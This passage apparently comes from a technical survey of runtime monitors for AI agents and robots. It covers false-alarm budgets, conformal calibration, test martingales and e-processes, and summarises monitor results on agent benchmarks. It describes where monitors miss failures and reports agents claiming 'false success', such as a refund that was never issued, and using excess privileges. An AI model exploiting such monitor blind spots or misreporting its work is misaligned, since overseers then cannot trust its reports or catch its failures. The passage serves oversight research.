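Leaving out the runs that ended within three steps raises the detection rate only to about 12 per cent. Among runs with four to eight steps left, the rate was still about 4 per cent, below the false-alarm budget. The monitor did well only on the 53 runs that continued for nine steps or more, catching half of them. Short failures can therefore explain most of the shortfall only if runs with up to eight steps left count as short. The long failures may also have been easier to detect for other reasons, for example because an agent stuck in a loop produces many odd steps.

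Another comparison supports the explanation. Dubey ran two agents on the same long research task with the same kinds of injected faults. At the same false-alarm budget, the monitor caught 57 per cent of the first agent's failures and 38 per cent of the second's. The second agent's failed runs typically lasted 4 steps after onset, compared with 8 for the first agent's. Among failures of similar length, the monitor caught 56 and 53 per cent, respectively.

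The same check is impossible on ATBench, which labels whole runs as safe or unsafe without marking where the failure began. Detection on ATBench varied with the kind of failure. The monitor caught 51 per cent of the runs in which an agent used more privileges than it should have, but only 4 per cent of those with inaccurate information. When an agent states a false figure in its usual manner, there is almost nothing unusual for this monitor to measure.

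For such errors, a fixed check can do better than any threshold. In one set of tasks the agent had to report a total, and Dubey wrote a program that recomputed it from the agent's tool results. The program caught 60 per cent of the failures with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, while the monitor caught 54 per cent with 11 false alarms. Zero false alarms in 63 runs is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 4.6 per cent. The check also works only where a program can recompute the answer.

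### High-ranking monitors and their first alerts

In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor of the same name on past runs from four benchmarks, labelled as successes or failures, to recognise when a run is within three steps of failing. They measured its ranking across all steps by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), then set a threshold at which about 10 per cent of successful runs would raise an alert.

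On WebArena, where agents carry out tasks in a web browser, the monitor's AUPRC was 0.900, the highest of the four, but it alerted on only 28.7 per cent of failed runs, and on 0.7 per cent before the final steps that counted as imminent failure. On TerminalBench, where agents type commands into a computer, the AUPRC was 0.557. The monitor alerted on 96.5 per cent of failed runs there, and on 17.8 per cent before the final steps.

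Part of the difference in AUPRC comes from the base rates. The WebArena runs averaged fewer than nine steps, so 36 per cent of steps were positive, compared with 7 per cent on TerminalBench. A random score would have an AUPRC equal to those percentages. In addition, 92 per cent of the WebArena runs failed, so a late step almost always belonged to a failing run. A monitor could therefore rank steps very well just by detecting that a run was nearly over, but this would not help it separate failed runs from successful ones, which also have late steps.

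A revision of the paper adds more recent browser runs, far more of which succeeded. On WebArena, the AUPRC fell to 0.836, yet the monitor now caught 51 per cent of failures at a false-alarm rate of 7.4 per cent. The two versions are not strictly comparable because the data and the definition of an alert both changed, but AUPRC again moved in the opposite direction from the share of failures caught.

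The revision also contains an extreme case of good detection despite a poor ranking. A much simpler detector, which measures how far a run's mix of actions departs from that of successful runs, had an AUPRC of 0.122 on TerminalBench, where random scores would get 0.070.

| Detector on TerminalBench | AUPRC | Successful runs with an alarm | Failed runs caught | Average share of run remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
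| PrefixGuard | 0.556 | 9.5% | 96.4% | 22% |
| Simple detector | 0.122 | 6.9% | 100% | 4% |

The simple detector caught every failed run with fewer false alarms, though usually near the end of the run. It can do this despite a low AUPRC over steps, because it only needs one step to score above the threshold to catch a run. The value of such a late alarm depends on what the helper can still do.

### A budget for flags instead of false alarms

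Some operators limit the number of cases their staff will review, whether or not the flags turn out to be right. Such a flag-rate budget applies to all episodes, while a false-alarm budget applies only to nominal ones. If $\pi$ is the share of episodes that need help, then

$$\text{flag rate} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}.$$

Suppose a flag-rate budget has the staff review 100 runs in every 1,000. In a week when nothing goes wrong, all 100 flags are false alarms. If 200 runs need help, even a perfect detector misses half of them. A fixed threshold set on nominal runs instead keeps the false-alarm rate steady and sends the staff more cases when more runs go wrong. A flag-rate budget is easier to calibrate because it needs only the scores of recent runs, not labels, but its threshold moves whenever the share of bad runs changes.

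*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) used flag rates to compare two detectors of "false success", in which an agent claims to have finished a task but the database shows otherwise. For example, a customer-service agent might report a refund that it never issued. The detectors were a simple classifier based on the words in the conversation and a large language model acting as judge, in the best of many configurations. Both scored finished runs, so staff could use the scores to choose which jobs to check afterwards, but not to step in during a run.

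The classifier had a higher AUROC than the judge, 0.83 against 0.64, and also caught more of the false successes. When each flagged the 10 per cent of runs it scored as most suspicious, the classifier caught 72 per cent of them and the judge 13 per cent.

The gap in detection is somewhat exaggerated, because the two figures come from test sets with different shares of false successes. The share is about 7 per cent in the classifier's test set and 45 per cent in the judge's, calculated by multiplying the flag rate by the precision and dividing by the share of false successes caught. When 45 per cent of runs are false successes, a detector that flags a tenth of all runs can catch at most 22 per cent of the false successes.

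The same figures also give each detector's FPR:

| Flag rate | Classifier: caught | Classifier: FPR | Judge: caught | Judge: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 1.5% | 6% | 4% |
| 10% | 72% | 5% | 13% | 8% |
| 20% | 89% | 15% | 25% | 16% |

Measured this way, the classifier is still far ahead. It caught 72 per cent at an FPR of 5 per cent, while the judge caught 13 per cent at an FPR of 8 per cent. On the classifier's mix of runs, the judge would have caught roughly 16 per cent by flagging a tenth of the runs. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong at its 5 per cent FPR, and Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should review.

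Advani identified the false successes mainly by searching the agent's closing message for certain phrases, so a detector that reads the same message might learn those phrases. This accounts for little of the result, because removing the closing message lowered the AUROC of a detector that read the whole conversation only from 0.932 to 0.924 on a random split of the data. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 per cent of them.

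### When conditions change after calibration

A locked threshold can also produce more false alarms than its certified budget allows. On AgentDojo, the activation monitor's threshold for the 10 per cent budget was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration maxima, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, and at most 8.9 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. In the test, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of the 75 cases with a safe attempt (18.7 per cent). The text-only and joint monitors each did so in 15 cases (20.0 per cent).

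Gao calculates that if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the probability of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17 per cent. The two sets shared the same agent, monitor and software, so the difference in user tasks was apparently enough to push the monitor over its false-alarm budget. The text-only monitor also exceeded the budget, so the cause can't be specific to activations.

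A monitor can exceed its false-alarm budget by chance, even when nothing has changed since calibration. On $\tau^2$-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks, PrefixGuard exceeded its 10 per cent budget in all 18 runs of the revised experiment, with average false-alarm rates between 10.8 and 13.1 per cent. Every run used the same split, with 718 successful episodes for calibration and another 718 for testing. Random differences between two groups of that size have a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 18 results are closer to one unlucky split than to 18 separate breaches.

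Changing the agent's underlying model can worsen a monitor's performance far more. Dubey calibrated a monitor on runs by an openly available model, Qwen 2.5, and used it unchanged on another, Llama 3.1, with matching tasks, tools and faults. It raised false alarms in 75 per cent of healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.527, close to chance, so changing the threshold could not have fixed it. The monitor had learned patterns of healthy behaviour that applied only to the first model. Its AUROC was 0.885 when it was refitted to the second. An operator who updates the agent's model should therefore expect to collect new healthy runs and recalibrate before relying on the trigger again.

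Moving to another kind of task has a similar but milder effect. Advani's word-based classifiers had AUROCs of about 0.83 to 0.85 on new tasks from familiar domains. When they were trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, the best average AUROC was 0.70. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to between 0.79 and 0.83. But false successes are hard to find without checking the database, so those examples may take a lot of work to collect.

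For robots, the change is often in the scene. Objects of a different size may be part of why FIPER exceeded its false-alarm budgets, and a shifted camera image made the OpenVLA monitor much worse.

False alarms can also fall mainly on one group of tasks while the overall rate stays within budget. At the 5 per cent budget on AgentDojo, the text-only monitor raised two false alarms in 75 cases, or 2.7 per cent. Both were among the 14 cases involving the messaging program Slack, a rate of 14 per cent. All of the correct detections were in Slack cases too, so agents working with the other programs had no effective protection at that budget. Two false alarms are too few to estimate a rate for Slack, but they show why Gao reports results by group.

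An operator can give each group its own threshold but must then calibrate each one separately. With four groups and a 5 per cent budget, certification takes 59 nominal episodes per group, or 236 in all, and AgentDojo had too few cases for that.

Another remedy is to calibrate on deliberately perturbed episodes. The operator moves the camera, rewords the instructions or swaps some tasks, keeps the episodes that still succeed and sets the threshold on the mixture. The conformal guarantee then covers new episodes drawn from the same mixture of conditions, but it does not cover changes the operator didn't think to include.

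A single threshold limits only the overall false-alarm rate. If a fifth of the episodes have a perturbed scene, a quarter of those could have false alarms without exceeding a 5 per cent budget, provided the ordinary episodes had none. Perturbed episodes probably also score higher, which raises the threshold and makes the monitor miss more failures in ordinary conditions. Using a separate threshold for perturbed scenes avoids this, but only if the operator can tell during the episode which kind of scene the robot is in.

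## How do conformal test martingales bound false alarms in continuous monitoring?

The budgets considered so far mostly apply to one episode with a known end. A delivery robot or a software agent may run for months without a natural break, and conditions may change at any point. A conformal test martingale monitors such runs by accumulating evidence that something has changed. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm, however long the run, stays below a limit the operator sets in advance. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the idea in 2003. The guarantee requires exchangeable scores, which an agent's successive states seldom provide.

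### From a score to an alarm

The method treats monitoring as gambling. A gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets at every step that the new score will be unusually high. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair and the gambler cannot expect to gain, so a large fortune is evidence of a change. At each step $n$ the monitor

1. computes the score $s_n$;
2. ranks it among all the scores so far, including those from calibration, which gives the conformal p-value
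$$p_n = \frac{\#\{i \le n : s_i \ge s_n\}}{n};$$
3. multiplies the capital by a bet $f(p_n)$, where $f$ is a non-negative function whose average over all p-values from 0 to 1 is 1;
4. raises an alarm if the capital has reached $1/\alpha$.

The p-value is the share of scores at least as high as the new one, counting the new one itself. If there are 99 earlier scores and the new one is the highest, its p-value is 1/100. When the scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. In *Testing randomness*, a review of the method, Vovk (2020) breaks ties with a random number, which makes these p-values exactly uniform and independent. The simpler formula above can only make them larger, which slightly reduces the winnings of a gambler who bets on small p-values but leaves the guarantee intact.

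A common choice of bet is the power bet, $f(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1. It is fair because

$$\int_0^1 \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}\,dp = 1 .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the capital grows when the p-value is below 0.25 and shrinks when it is above. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by 0.71. If the operator accepts a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100. Three p-values of 0.01 at the start take the capital from 1 to 5, 25 and then 125, which triggers the alarm. If the p-values are independent, the probability of three in a row this small is one in a million.

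### Why the bound covers every moment

If the bets are fair, then with $S_n$ for the capital after step $n$,

$$P(S_n \ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n) \le \alpha .$$

This is Ville's inequality, from 1939. To see why it holds, we can imagine many gamblers who each stop playing when their capital reaches $1/\alpha$. Stopping early doesn't make a fair game profitable, so their average capital is still 1 at every step. Nobody has less than zero, and each gambler who has stopped has at least $1/\alpha$. If a share $q$ of them has stopped by step $n$, then $q/\alpha$ can be at most 1, so $q$ is at most $\alpha$. This is true for every $n$, so the same limit applies to a run of any length.

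A threshold applied separately at each step has no such limit, because its false alarms accumulate. With independent p-values and a threshold of 0.01, 99.3 per cent of the lander's 500-step flights would have at least one false alarm, and a run that never ended would be certain to have one. The gambler avoids this accumulation because he loses money on ordinary steps. When an isolated small p-value multiplies his capital by five, the earlier steps have usually already shrunk it by more than a factor of five.

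Vovk shows the effect on a collection of 9,298 handwritten digits, using a more elaborate bet. The digits are not exchangeable in their original order, and the capital rises from 1 to about $5\times10^{18}$. When the same digits come in random order, the capital ends at 0.014.

The power bet gains only from small p-values. If a frozen camera made the next image unusually easy to predict, a prediction-error score would fall, the p-values would be large, and the gambler would lose. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) uses a different bet, which multiplies the capital by $1+\lambda(u-0.5)$, where $u$ is the position of the new score among ordinary scores, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. The monitor learns $\lambda$ from earlier values of $u$, so it can bet on low scores as well as high ones. The bet stays fair as long as the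 monitor fixes $\lambda$ before the next score arrives.

### Why past test scores have to join the calibration set

Comparing every new score with one fixed set of calibration scores would be simpler, but the resulting p-values depend on one another because they share the same random calibration sample, as Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) point out in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*. Each p-value is valid by itself, but Ville's inequality requires every bet to be fair given all the earlier results.

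If the calibration set is fixed at 19 scores, the first new score has a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the 19 were probably on the low side, and the chance that the second new score also exceeds them all is 2 in 21, or 9.5 per cent. After ten such scores in a row, the chance for the next is 11 in 30. The gambler still receives odds that assume 1 in 20, so the bets have become favourable even though the distribution of scores has not changed. Over a long enough run, a gambler who adjusts the bets can make a large profit from even a slight bias in the calibration set.

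Adding each new score to the set after ranking it removes the problem. The second new score then has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding all 20 others, whether or not the first exceeded all the scores before it. The order of the earlier scores doesn't help predict where the next will rank.

The growing set makes a change harder to detect over time, because the changed scores join it too and gradually become normal. Suppose there are 100 nominal scores and every score after the change exceeds all of them. The first changed score has a p-value of 1/101. By the hundredth, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and after about 210 changed scores the power bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ typically loses money again. The gambler responds slowly to a weaker change, which may therefore never raise an alarm.

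### What quiet periods cost

Ordinary steps also lengthen the detection delay. Suppose that the p-value is 0.5 for 20 steps before the trouble starts. The capital falls to $0.71^{20}$, or about 0.001, and the gambler now needs eight p-values of 0.01 to reach 100 instead of three. (Real p-values vary, and the small ones among them win something back. After 20 ordinary steps the typical capital is nearer 0.02, and six would be enough.)

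In a fair game, the typical gambler loses nearly everything, while the average capital stays at 1 because a very few lucky gamblers hold most of the money. The typical gambler keeps losing for as long as the quiet period lasts, so a martingale may take a long time to recover its value if the change comes late, as Vovk notes.

A mixture helps somewhat. It divides the initial capital among several gamblers with different values of $\varepsilon$ and raises an alarm when their combined capital reaches $1/\alpha$. The sum of fair games is fair, so Ville's inequality still applies. With 19 values of $\varepsilon$, from 0.05 to 0.95, the combined capital after the 20 quiet steps is about 0.1, a hundred times more than with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ alone. It still takes eight p-values of 0.01 to reach 100, because most of the remaining capital belongs to the cautious gamblers, and theirs grows slowly.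 The mixture raises the alarm sooner than the single bet after longer quiet periods. If a fault begins at step 166, as in the lander benchmark, and every earlier p-value is 0.5, the mixture needs 30 p-values of 0.01 and the single bet needs 39.

Restarts deal with the losses directly. The conformal CUSUM procedure raises an alarm when the capital has grown by a factor $c$ since any earlier step, so what the gambler lost before the low point no longer matters. The conformal Shiryaev-Roberts procedure instead adds up the growth since every earlier step:

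$$\text{CUSUM: } \max_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \ge c, \qquad \text{Shiryaev-Roberts: } \sum_{i<n} \frac{S_n}{S_i} \ge c .$$

With both CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts, three p-values of 0.01 are enough to reach $c = 100$ no matter when the fault begins, but the guarantee is weaker. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum is like the value of a fund into which someone pays 1 before every step. If the game is fair, the fund's expected value equals the expected amount paid in, which is the expected number of steps. The fund is worth at least $c$ at the first alarm, so the expected number of steps to that alarm is at least $c$. The same bound applies to CUSUM, which never raises an alarm earlier than Shiryaev-Roberts because the largest term cannot exceed the sum. Vovk also shows that, in the long run, the share of steps with a false alarm is at most $1/c$.

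Bounding this expected time, called the average run length, limits how often false alarms occur but not the chance of ever having one. If the average run length is finite, a false alarm is certain to occur eventually. With $c = 100$, the bound allows as many as five false alarms per 500 nominal steps. The average run length can also be long even when many runs have early alarms. For example, a trigger that fires at the first step in half of all runs and at step 20,000 in the other half has an average run length of about 10,000.

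*Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, 2026) rules out this last possibility for its restarted procedures. With a threshold of $\gamma$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $m$ steps is at most $m/\gamma$. For a budget of 1 per cent over a 500-step flight, $\gamma$ has to be 50,000.

They also found a way to restart without giving up Ville's bound. A new gambler starts at every step $k$, but the gamblers share a total of at most 1, so later ones get less. In one version, the shares are proportional to $k^{-1.1}$. The gambler who starts at step 166 receives about 1/2,900 of the money and must multiply it by 290,000 to raise an alarm, which takes eight p-values of 0.01. The table compares the rules, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in all but the mixture. The middle columns show how many consecutive p-values of 0.01 each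 rule needs to raise an alarm after a quiet period of p-values at 0.5.

| Rule | No quiet steps | 20 quiet steps | 165 quiet steps | Guarantee if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single bet, alarm at 100 | 3 | 8 | 39 | at most a 1% chance of any false alarm |
| Mixture of 19 bets, alarm at 100 | 3 | 8 | 30 | at most a 1% chance of any false alarm |
| CUSUM, alarm at 100 | 3 | 3 | 3 | first false alarm after 100 steps or more on average |
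| CUSUM, alarm at 50,000 | 7 | 7 | 7 | at most a 1% chance within 500 steps |
| Weighted restarts, alarm at 100 | 5 | 7 | 8 | at most a 1% chance of any false alarm |

For an agent whose episodes have a known maximum length, CUSUM with the higher threshold does about as well as the weighted version and is easier to set up. Weighted restarts are more useful for a run with no end.

### How short the delay can be

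Bhattacharyya and Ramdas proved in September 2026 that restarts of this kind are close to the best possible. Let the change come after $T$ observations, and let $D$ be the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the new conditions from the old. This is the average, over observations made after the change, of the logarithm of how much likelier each one is under the new conditions. When $T$ is large, their method has a delay of about

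$$\frac{\log T}{D}$$

while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below $\alpha$. If the operator asks for an average run length of $\gamma$ instead, the delay is about $\log \gamma / D$. To leading order, no other procedure with the same guarantee can do better in the worst case, over the class of late changes they consider.

For a normally distributed score whose mean rises by 1.2 standard deviations, $D$ is 0.72. The leading term then gives a delay of about 10 observations for a change after 1,000 and about 19 for a change after a million. Without restarts, the delay can grow in proportion to $T$. In one example, the gambler uses the ideal bet for the coming change, yet the delay almost certainly exceeds 9 per cent of $T$ when $T$ is large, which would be about 90,000 observations for a change after a million. The existing conformal CUSUM and Shiryaev-Roberts procedures can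 also have long delays, of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$. One reason is that dividing a mixture's capital by its earlier value does not restore the money that the aggressive gamblers lost before the change. The new procedures divide the money afresh among the gamblers at every restart.

In a simulation with this rise of 1.2 standard deviations, the weighted restarts detected the latest change tested about 350 times faster than a plain martingale. The plain martingale was at a particular disadvantage because the bet was very aggressive, with $\varepsilon = 0.15$. This bet typically loses almost two-thirds of its capital at each ordinary step, compared with less than a fifth for $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The optimality proof also applies to a version that learns its score from the data, while the simulation used a fixed score.

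The theorem requires independent observations both before and after the change. It therefore establishes how to bet on exchangeable scores, but an operator still has to find exchangeable scores in an agent's behaviour.

### Consecutive states are not exchangeable

A lander starts high and ends on the ground, so a flight with its steps shuffled would not resemble a real one. When Mittag and colleagues tested detectors on fault-free flights, most of the detectors' scores rose towards the end, and a martingale's capital can grow on such a rise. Suppose a score climbs steadily and the monitor has no earlier flights for comparison. Each new score is then the highest so far, so the p-value at step $n$ is $1/n$. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the capital passes 100 at step 17, although nothing is wrong.

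Using calibration scores from earlier flights would reduce the effect of a trend, but low p-values would still cluster. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row are a one-in-a-million event only if the steps are independent. If a harmless gust makes the lander's motion look odd for three steps, the martingale counts the same evidence three times and raises a false alarm. Smoothing the scores makes this problem worse.

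Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured what this kind of overlap does to the guarantee. They studied forecasting models that predict the next 96 values of a series, such as weather or traffic readings, and a monitor that scores the errors of each forecast. A new forecast at every step means that two consecutive scores share 95 of the 96 observed values. In October 2026 they reported a simulation in which nothing ever changed, with 60 runs of 20,000 steps and an $\alpha$ of 5 per cent, so that at most three false alarms would be expected:

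| Noise in the simulated series | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|
| drawn afresh for every forecast | 2 or 3 of 60 |
| shared by overlapping forecasts | 58 or 59 of 60 |

Both rows used the same score, bet and threshold. The small variation comes from random tie-breaking. Keeping only every 96th score restored the guarantee, because those scores share no observed values.

The martingale raised an alarm in all 180 replays of recorded data, whereas exchangeable scores would have led to alarms in at most nine. Some of the alarms may have been correct, because the records may contain real changes, but diagnostic tests also found strong dependence between the p-values. Using only every 96th score cut the share of tested sequences with an alarm from about two-thirds to 3 or 4 per cent. This result is encouraging, but it does not guarantee the false-alarm bound, because errors 96 steps apart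 in real weather can still be related.

The same study found a second problem, which would also affect an agent that keeps learning. In another simulation, the system was still estimating the size of its own errors, and the scores drifted upwards as the estimate settled. The martingale raised an alarm in all 60 runs, but in only one when Han and colleagues held the estimate fixed. The alarms could also do damage, because the system responded to each by resetting part of what it had learned. In one set of 450 runs, the forecasts diverged 60 times with this reset and once without it.

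These were forecasting models, which take no actions, so the rates do not carry over to agents. But the overlap has close counterparts in robotics, in STAC's overlapping plans and FIPER's windowed novelty score. Feeding either method's score into a martingale at every step would break the assumption in the same way. Discarding most of the scores to remove the overlap would help, but a 500-step flight contains only five non-overlapping blocks of 96 steps. Some e-processes instead use bets that are fair under a null hypothesis that allows dependent steps.

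### A braking system monitored frame by frame

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, used martingales within an episode despite the dependence. In a driving simulator, a neural network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller trained by reinforcement learning applied the brakes. They trained the network with little or no rain, then raised the rain above that range in some episodes. The rain affected only the images. In one of these episodes, the distance estimate was off by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

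Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a martingale computed from consecutive images would keep growing even in ordinary conditions. One of their two detectors therefore recomputes the martingale from only the p-values of the last 5 to 20 images. They argue that consecutive images differ mainly by random noise over so short a time. The other detector uses a network trained on ordinary driving to reconstruct each image several times, and computes a p-value from the error of each reconstruction. It then accumulates the resulting martingale values over time with a CUSUM rule.

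| Detector | False alarms in 108 episodes | Missed in 92 episodes | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Window of recent images | 0 to 2 | 0 | 12 to 21 frames |
| Several reconstructions per image | 0 to 2 | 0 | 18 to 20 frames |

The ranges cover different settings. At 20 frames per second, the delays are between 0.6 seconds and just over a second, and the manoeuvre takes about seven seconds.

These are good results for a within-episode trigger, but Ville's inequality does little to explain them. Both detectors compare all images with one fixed set of 2,040 calibration images. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose their thresholds by searching for an average delay below 25 frames, so the thresholds do not correspond to any $\alpha$. The evidence for a low false-alarm rate is the count of zero false alarms in 108 episodes, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.7 per cent. In one ordinary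 episode, the network reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly, and the p-values were small until the car had passed it. The martingale counts ten reconstructions of one image as ten pieces of evidence, although they amount to roughly one.

In a second test, black lines painted on the road misled a self-driving controller. The detectors raised an alarm in all 105 episodes, 69 of which ended in a crash. In the other 36, the detectors correctly flagged novel conditions, but the alarms would count as false if the goal were to predict crashes.

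### One score per episode

An operator can restore the guarantee by taking one score from each episode, because independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable. That score can be the highest, as in calibration on episode maxima, or the one at a randomly chosen step. Choosing a random step also avoids any trend within the episode, because the step is equally likely to come from the early or late part.

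This kind of monitor is slow to raise an alarm. With 30 earlier flights, a new record has a p-value of 1/31 and multiplies the capital by only 2.8. Even if every later flight also set a record, the single bet with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would not reach 100 until the fifth record. The monitor can detect a worn engine or a slowly fogging lens and lead the operator to stop further flights, but it can't call the expert during the current one. It also requires the flights themselves to be exchangeable, which may not hold for several in a row on one windy afternoon, because they resemble each other more than flights from different days.

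Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, built such a monitor for an aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. From each run they draw one image at random and pair it with a randomly drawn image from earlier runs. A small neural network then guesses which of the two is more recent. If nothing has changed, the guess is right half the time, however good the network is. A right guess multiplies the capital by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, which average to 1. (For the bound to hold exactly, the chance has to be one half given all the earlier guesses, and using a fresh earlier image for each pair ensures this.)

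The alarm sounds when the capital reaches 100, which takes at least 13 right guesses. In a flight simulator, Luo and colleagues trained the network on morning and afternoon images, then showed it evening images in chronological order. They compared it with two conformal martingales that score each new image by its distance to the nearest earlier image. One measures distance between the images, and the other between features from a trained network.

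| Monitor | Average delay in runs | Missed in 100 trials | False alarms in 300 trials without a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the more recent image | 14.5 | 0 | 2 |
| Distance between features | 37.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Distance between images | 161.2 | 34 | 2 |

All three monitors stayed below the 1 per cent limit on false alarms. Their delays differ by a factor of eleven because the delay, unlike the guarantee, depends heavily on the score. The first monitor's average delay is only one or two runs above the minimum of 13, so its network must have predicted correctly nearly every time, even on early-evening images that look much like daytime ones. Part of its advantage comes from retraining the network after every run, which lets it learn what is new about recent images.

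Luo and colleagues also tested the monitor on a small robot that floats across a granite table towards a docking target. After every run they stuck another white strip over the target to imitate paint chipping with use. The monitor raised an alarm at run 21, and the robot first failed to dock at run 30. Neither of the other two monitors had raised an alarm by then. This test was a single sequence of runs, and the damage grew slowly enough to leave time for a warning. Luo and colleagues do not intend the method for sudden faults within a run, because one odd run is not enough to distinguish a change in conditions from a rare event.

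## What sequential tests apply when the steps of an episode depend on one another?

A martingale updated with one score per episode keeps its guarantee but can't trigger a call to the expert during the current episode. Betting within an episode requires odds that stay fair even though each step depends on the ones before it. Several recent methods get such odds by replacing the null hypothesis that the steps are exchangeable with one that describes how a healthy episode unfolds, including how each new score depends on the earlier ones. A bet is acceptable if, whatever has happened so far, it multiplies the capital by 1 or less on average while the episode is healthy. Ville's inequality then holds as before, with the alarm raised when the capital reaches $1/\alpha$.

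The difficulty moves to the description of a healthy episode, which someone has to learn from data or assume.

### Betting on the scores of failed runs

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, apply this idea to language-model agents. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's work after every step. A run is nominal if its final answer is correct. Let $p_{\text{ok}}$ be the probability density of a sequence of scores in successful runs and $p_{\text{fail}}$ its density in failed ones. The capital after step $t$ is their ratio:

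$$M_t = \frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{ok}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)} .$$

Each new score multiplies the capital by $p_{\text{fail}}(s_t \mid \text{past})/p_{\text{ok}}(s_t \mid \text{past})$. In a successful run, the average of this factor is

$$\int p_{\text{ok}}(s \mid \text{past})\,\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s \mid \text{past})}{p_{\text{ok}}(s \mid \text{past})}\,ds = \int p_{\text{fail}}(s \mid \text{past})\,ds = 1,$$

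so the bet is fair however strongly the scores depend on one another.

When scores depend on one another, a repeated high score can add much less evidence than the first. Suppose every score is either high or ordinary. The first score is high in 10 per cent of successful runs and 40 per cent of failed ones. After a high score, the next is also high 80 per cent of the time in successful runs and 90 per cent in failed ones. A high first score multiplies the capital by 4, but a second and a third each multiply it by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which brings it to 5.1. A gambler who ignored the dependence would multiply by 4 each time and reach 64. With a 5 per cent budget, the alarm sounds when the capital reaches 20, so this gambler would exceed the budget by raising a false alarm within three steps in $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.8$, or 6.4 per cent, of successful runs.

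The ratio is also the best bet in the sense that no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm of the capital in failed runs.

Nobody knows the two densities, however. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore train a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the chance $g_t$ that a run with these scores so far will succeed. If $\pi$ is the share of runs that fail, Bayes' rule gives

$$\hat{M}_t = \frac{1-g_t}{g_t}\cdot\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

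With 40 per cent of runs failing and a 10 per cent estimated chance of success, the capital is $9 \times 1.5 = 13.5$.

An estimated ratio is no longer exactly fair, so Ville's bound no longer applies. One can correct this by treating $\hat{M}_t$ as an ordinary score and setting a certified threshold from its highest values in held-out successful runs, as for episode maxima. A badly estimated ratio then reduces detection but does not raise the false-alarm rate above the certified level. The final guarantee comes from the exchangeability of the runs, and the betting theory is used only to construct a good score.

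For a total budget of 5 per cent, Sadhuka and colleagues' certificate needs at least 116 successful runs. Their settings certify a false-alarm rate of 4.5 per cent with 99.5 per cent confidence, and adding the 0.5 per cent chance of a bad calibration gives an average rate of at most 5 per cent. An operator who wants only that average could use the plain rank rule, which needs 19 successful runs. Training the classifiers takes further runs, including failed ones. In the experiments, a few hundred labelled runs were enough for both calibration and training.

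The gain in detection can be large. These are the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with a budget of 40 per cent:

| Score and threshold | False alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, Ville's threshold relaxed at the last step | 41% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio, certified threshold | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score, certified threshold | 12% | 36% |

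The last two rows compare the scores at different false-alarm rates, because the certified threshold on the verifier's own score produced less than a third of the false alarms its budget allowed. Choosing at random between the first and last rows gives a fairer comparison. At a false-alarm rate of 31 per cent, that mixture would catch about 55 per cent of failures, well below the ratio's 78 per cent. The ratio therefore improved the ranking here, though few operators would accept a 31 per cent false-alarm rate.

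### Betting on how often a rule fires

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, avoid estimating densities. Their monitor gives only a 1 (it fires) or a 0 at each step. It consists of several rules about tool errors, repeated actions, edits and similar events, and it fires when any of them holds. The gambler bets that it will fire more often than a reference level $p_0$. With $X_t$ for the monitor's output and a fixed stake $\lambda$, each step multiplies the capital by

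$$\frac{e^{\lambda X_t}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}} .$$

The denominator is the numerator's expected value when the chance of firing is exactly $p_0$, so the bet breaks even on average at $p_0$ and loses money on average below it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method with a small open model, Ministral 3 8B, on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software bugs to fix. They learned the rules from 180 runs, 34 of them successful. At each step from step 50 onwards, they calculated the share of steps so far at which the monitor had fired. They took the highest share from each successful run and dropped the top three values, as a 10 per cent allowance permits, which left a maximum of 0.68. For failed runs, they took each run's lowest share and dropped the lowest values under a 60 per cent allowance, which left a minimum of 0.88. The reference level is the midpoint, 0.78.

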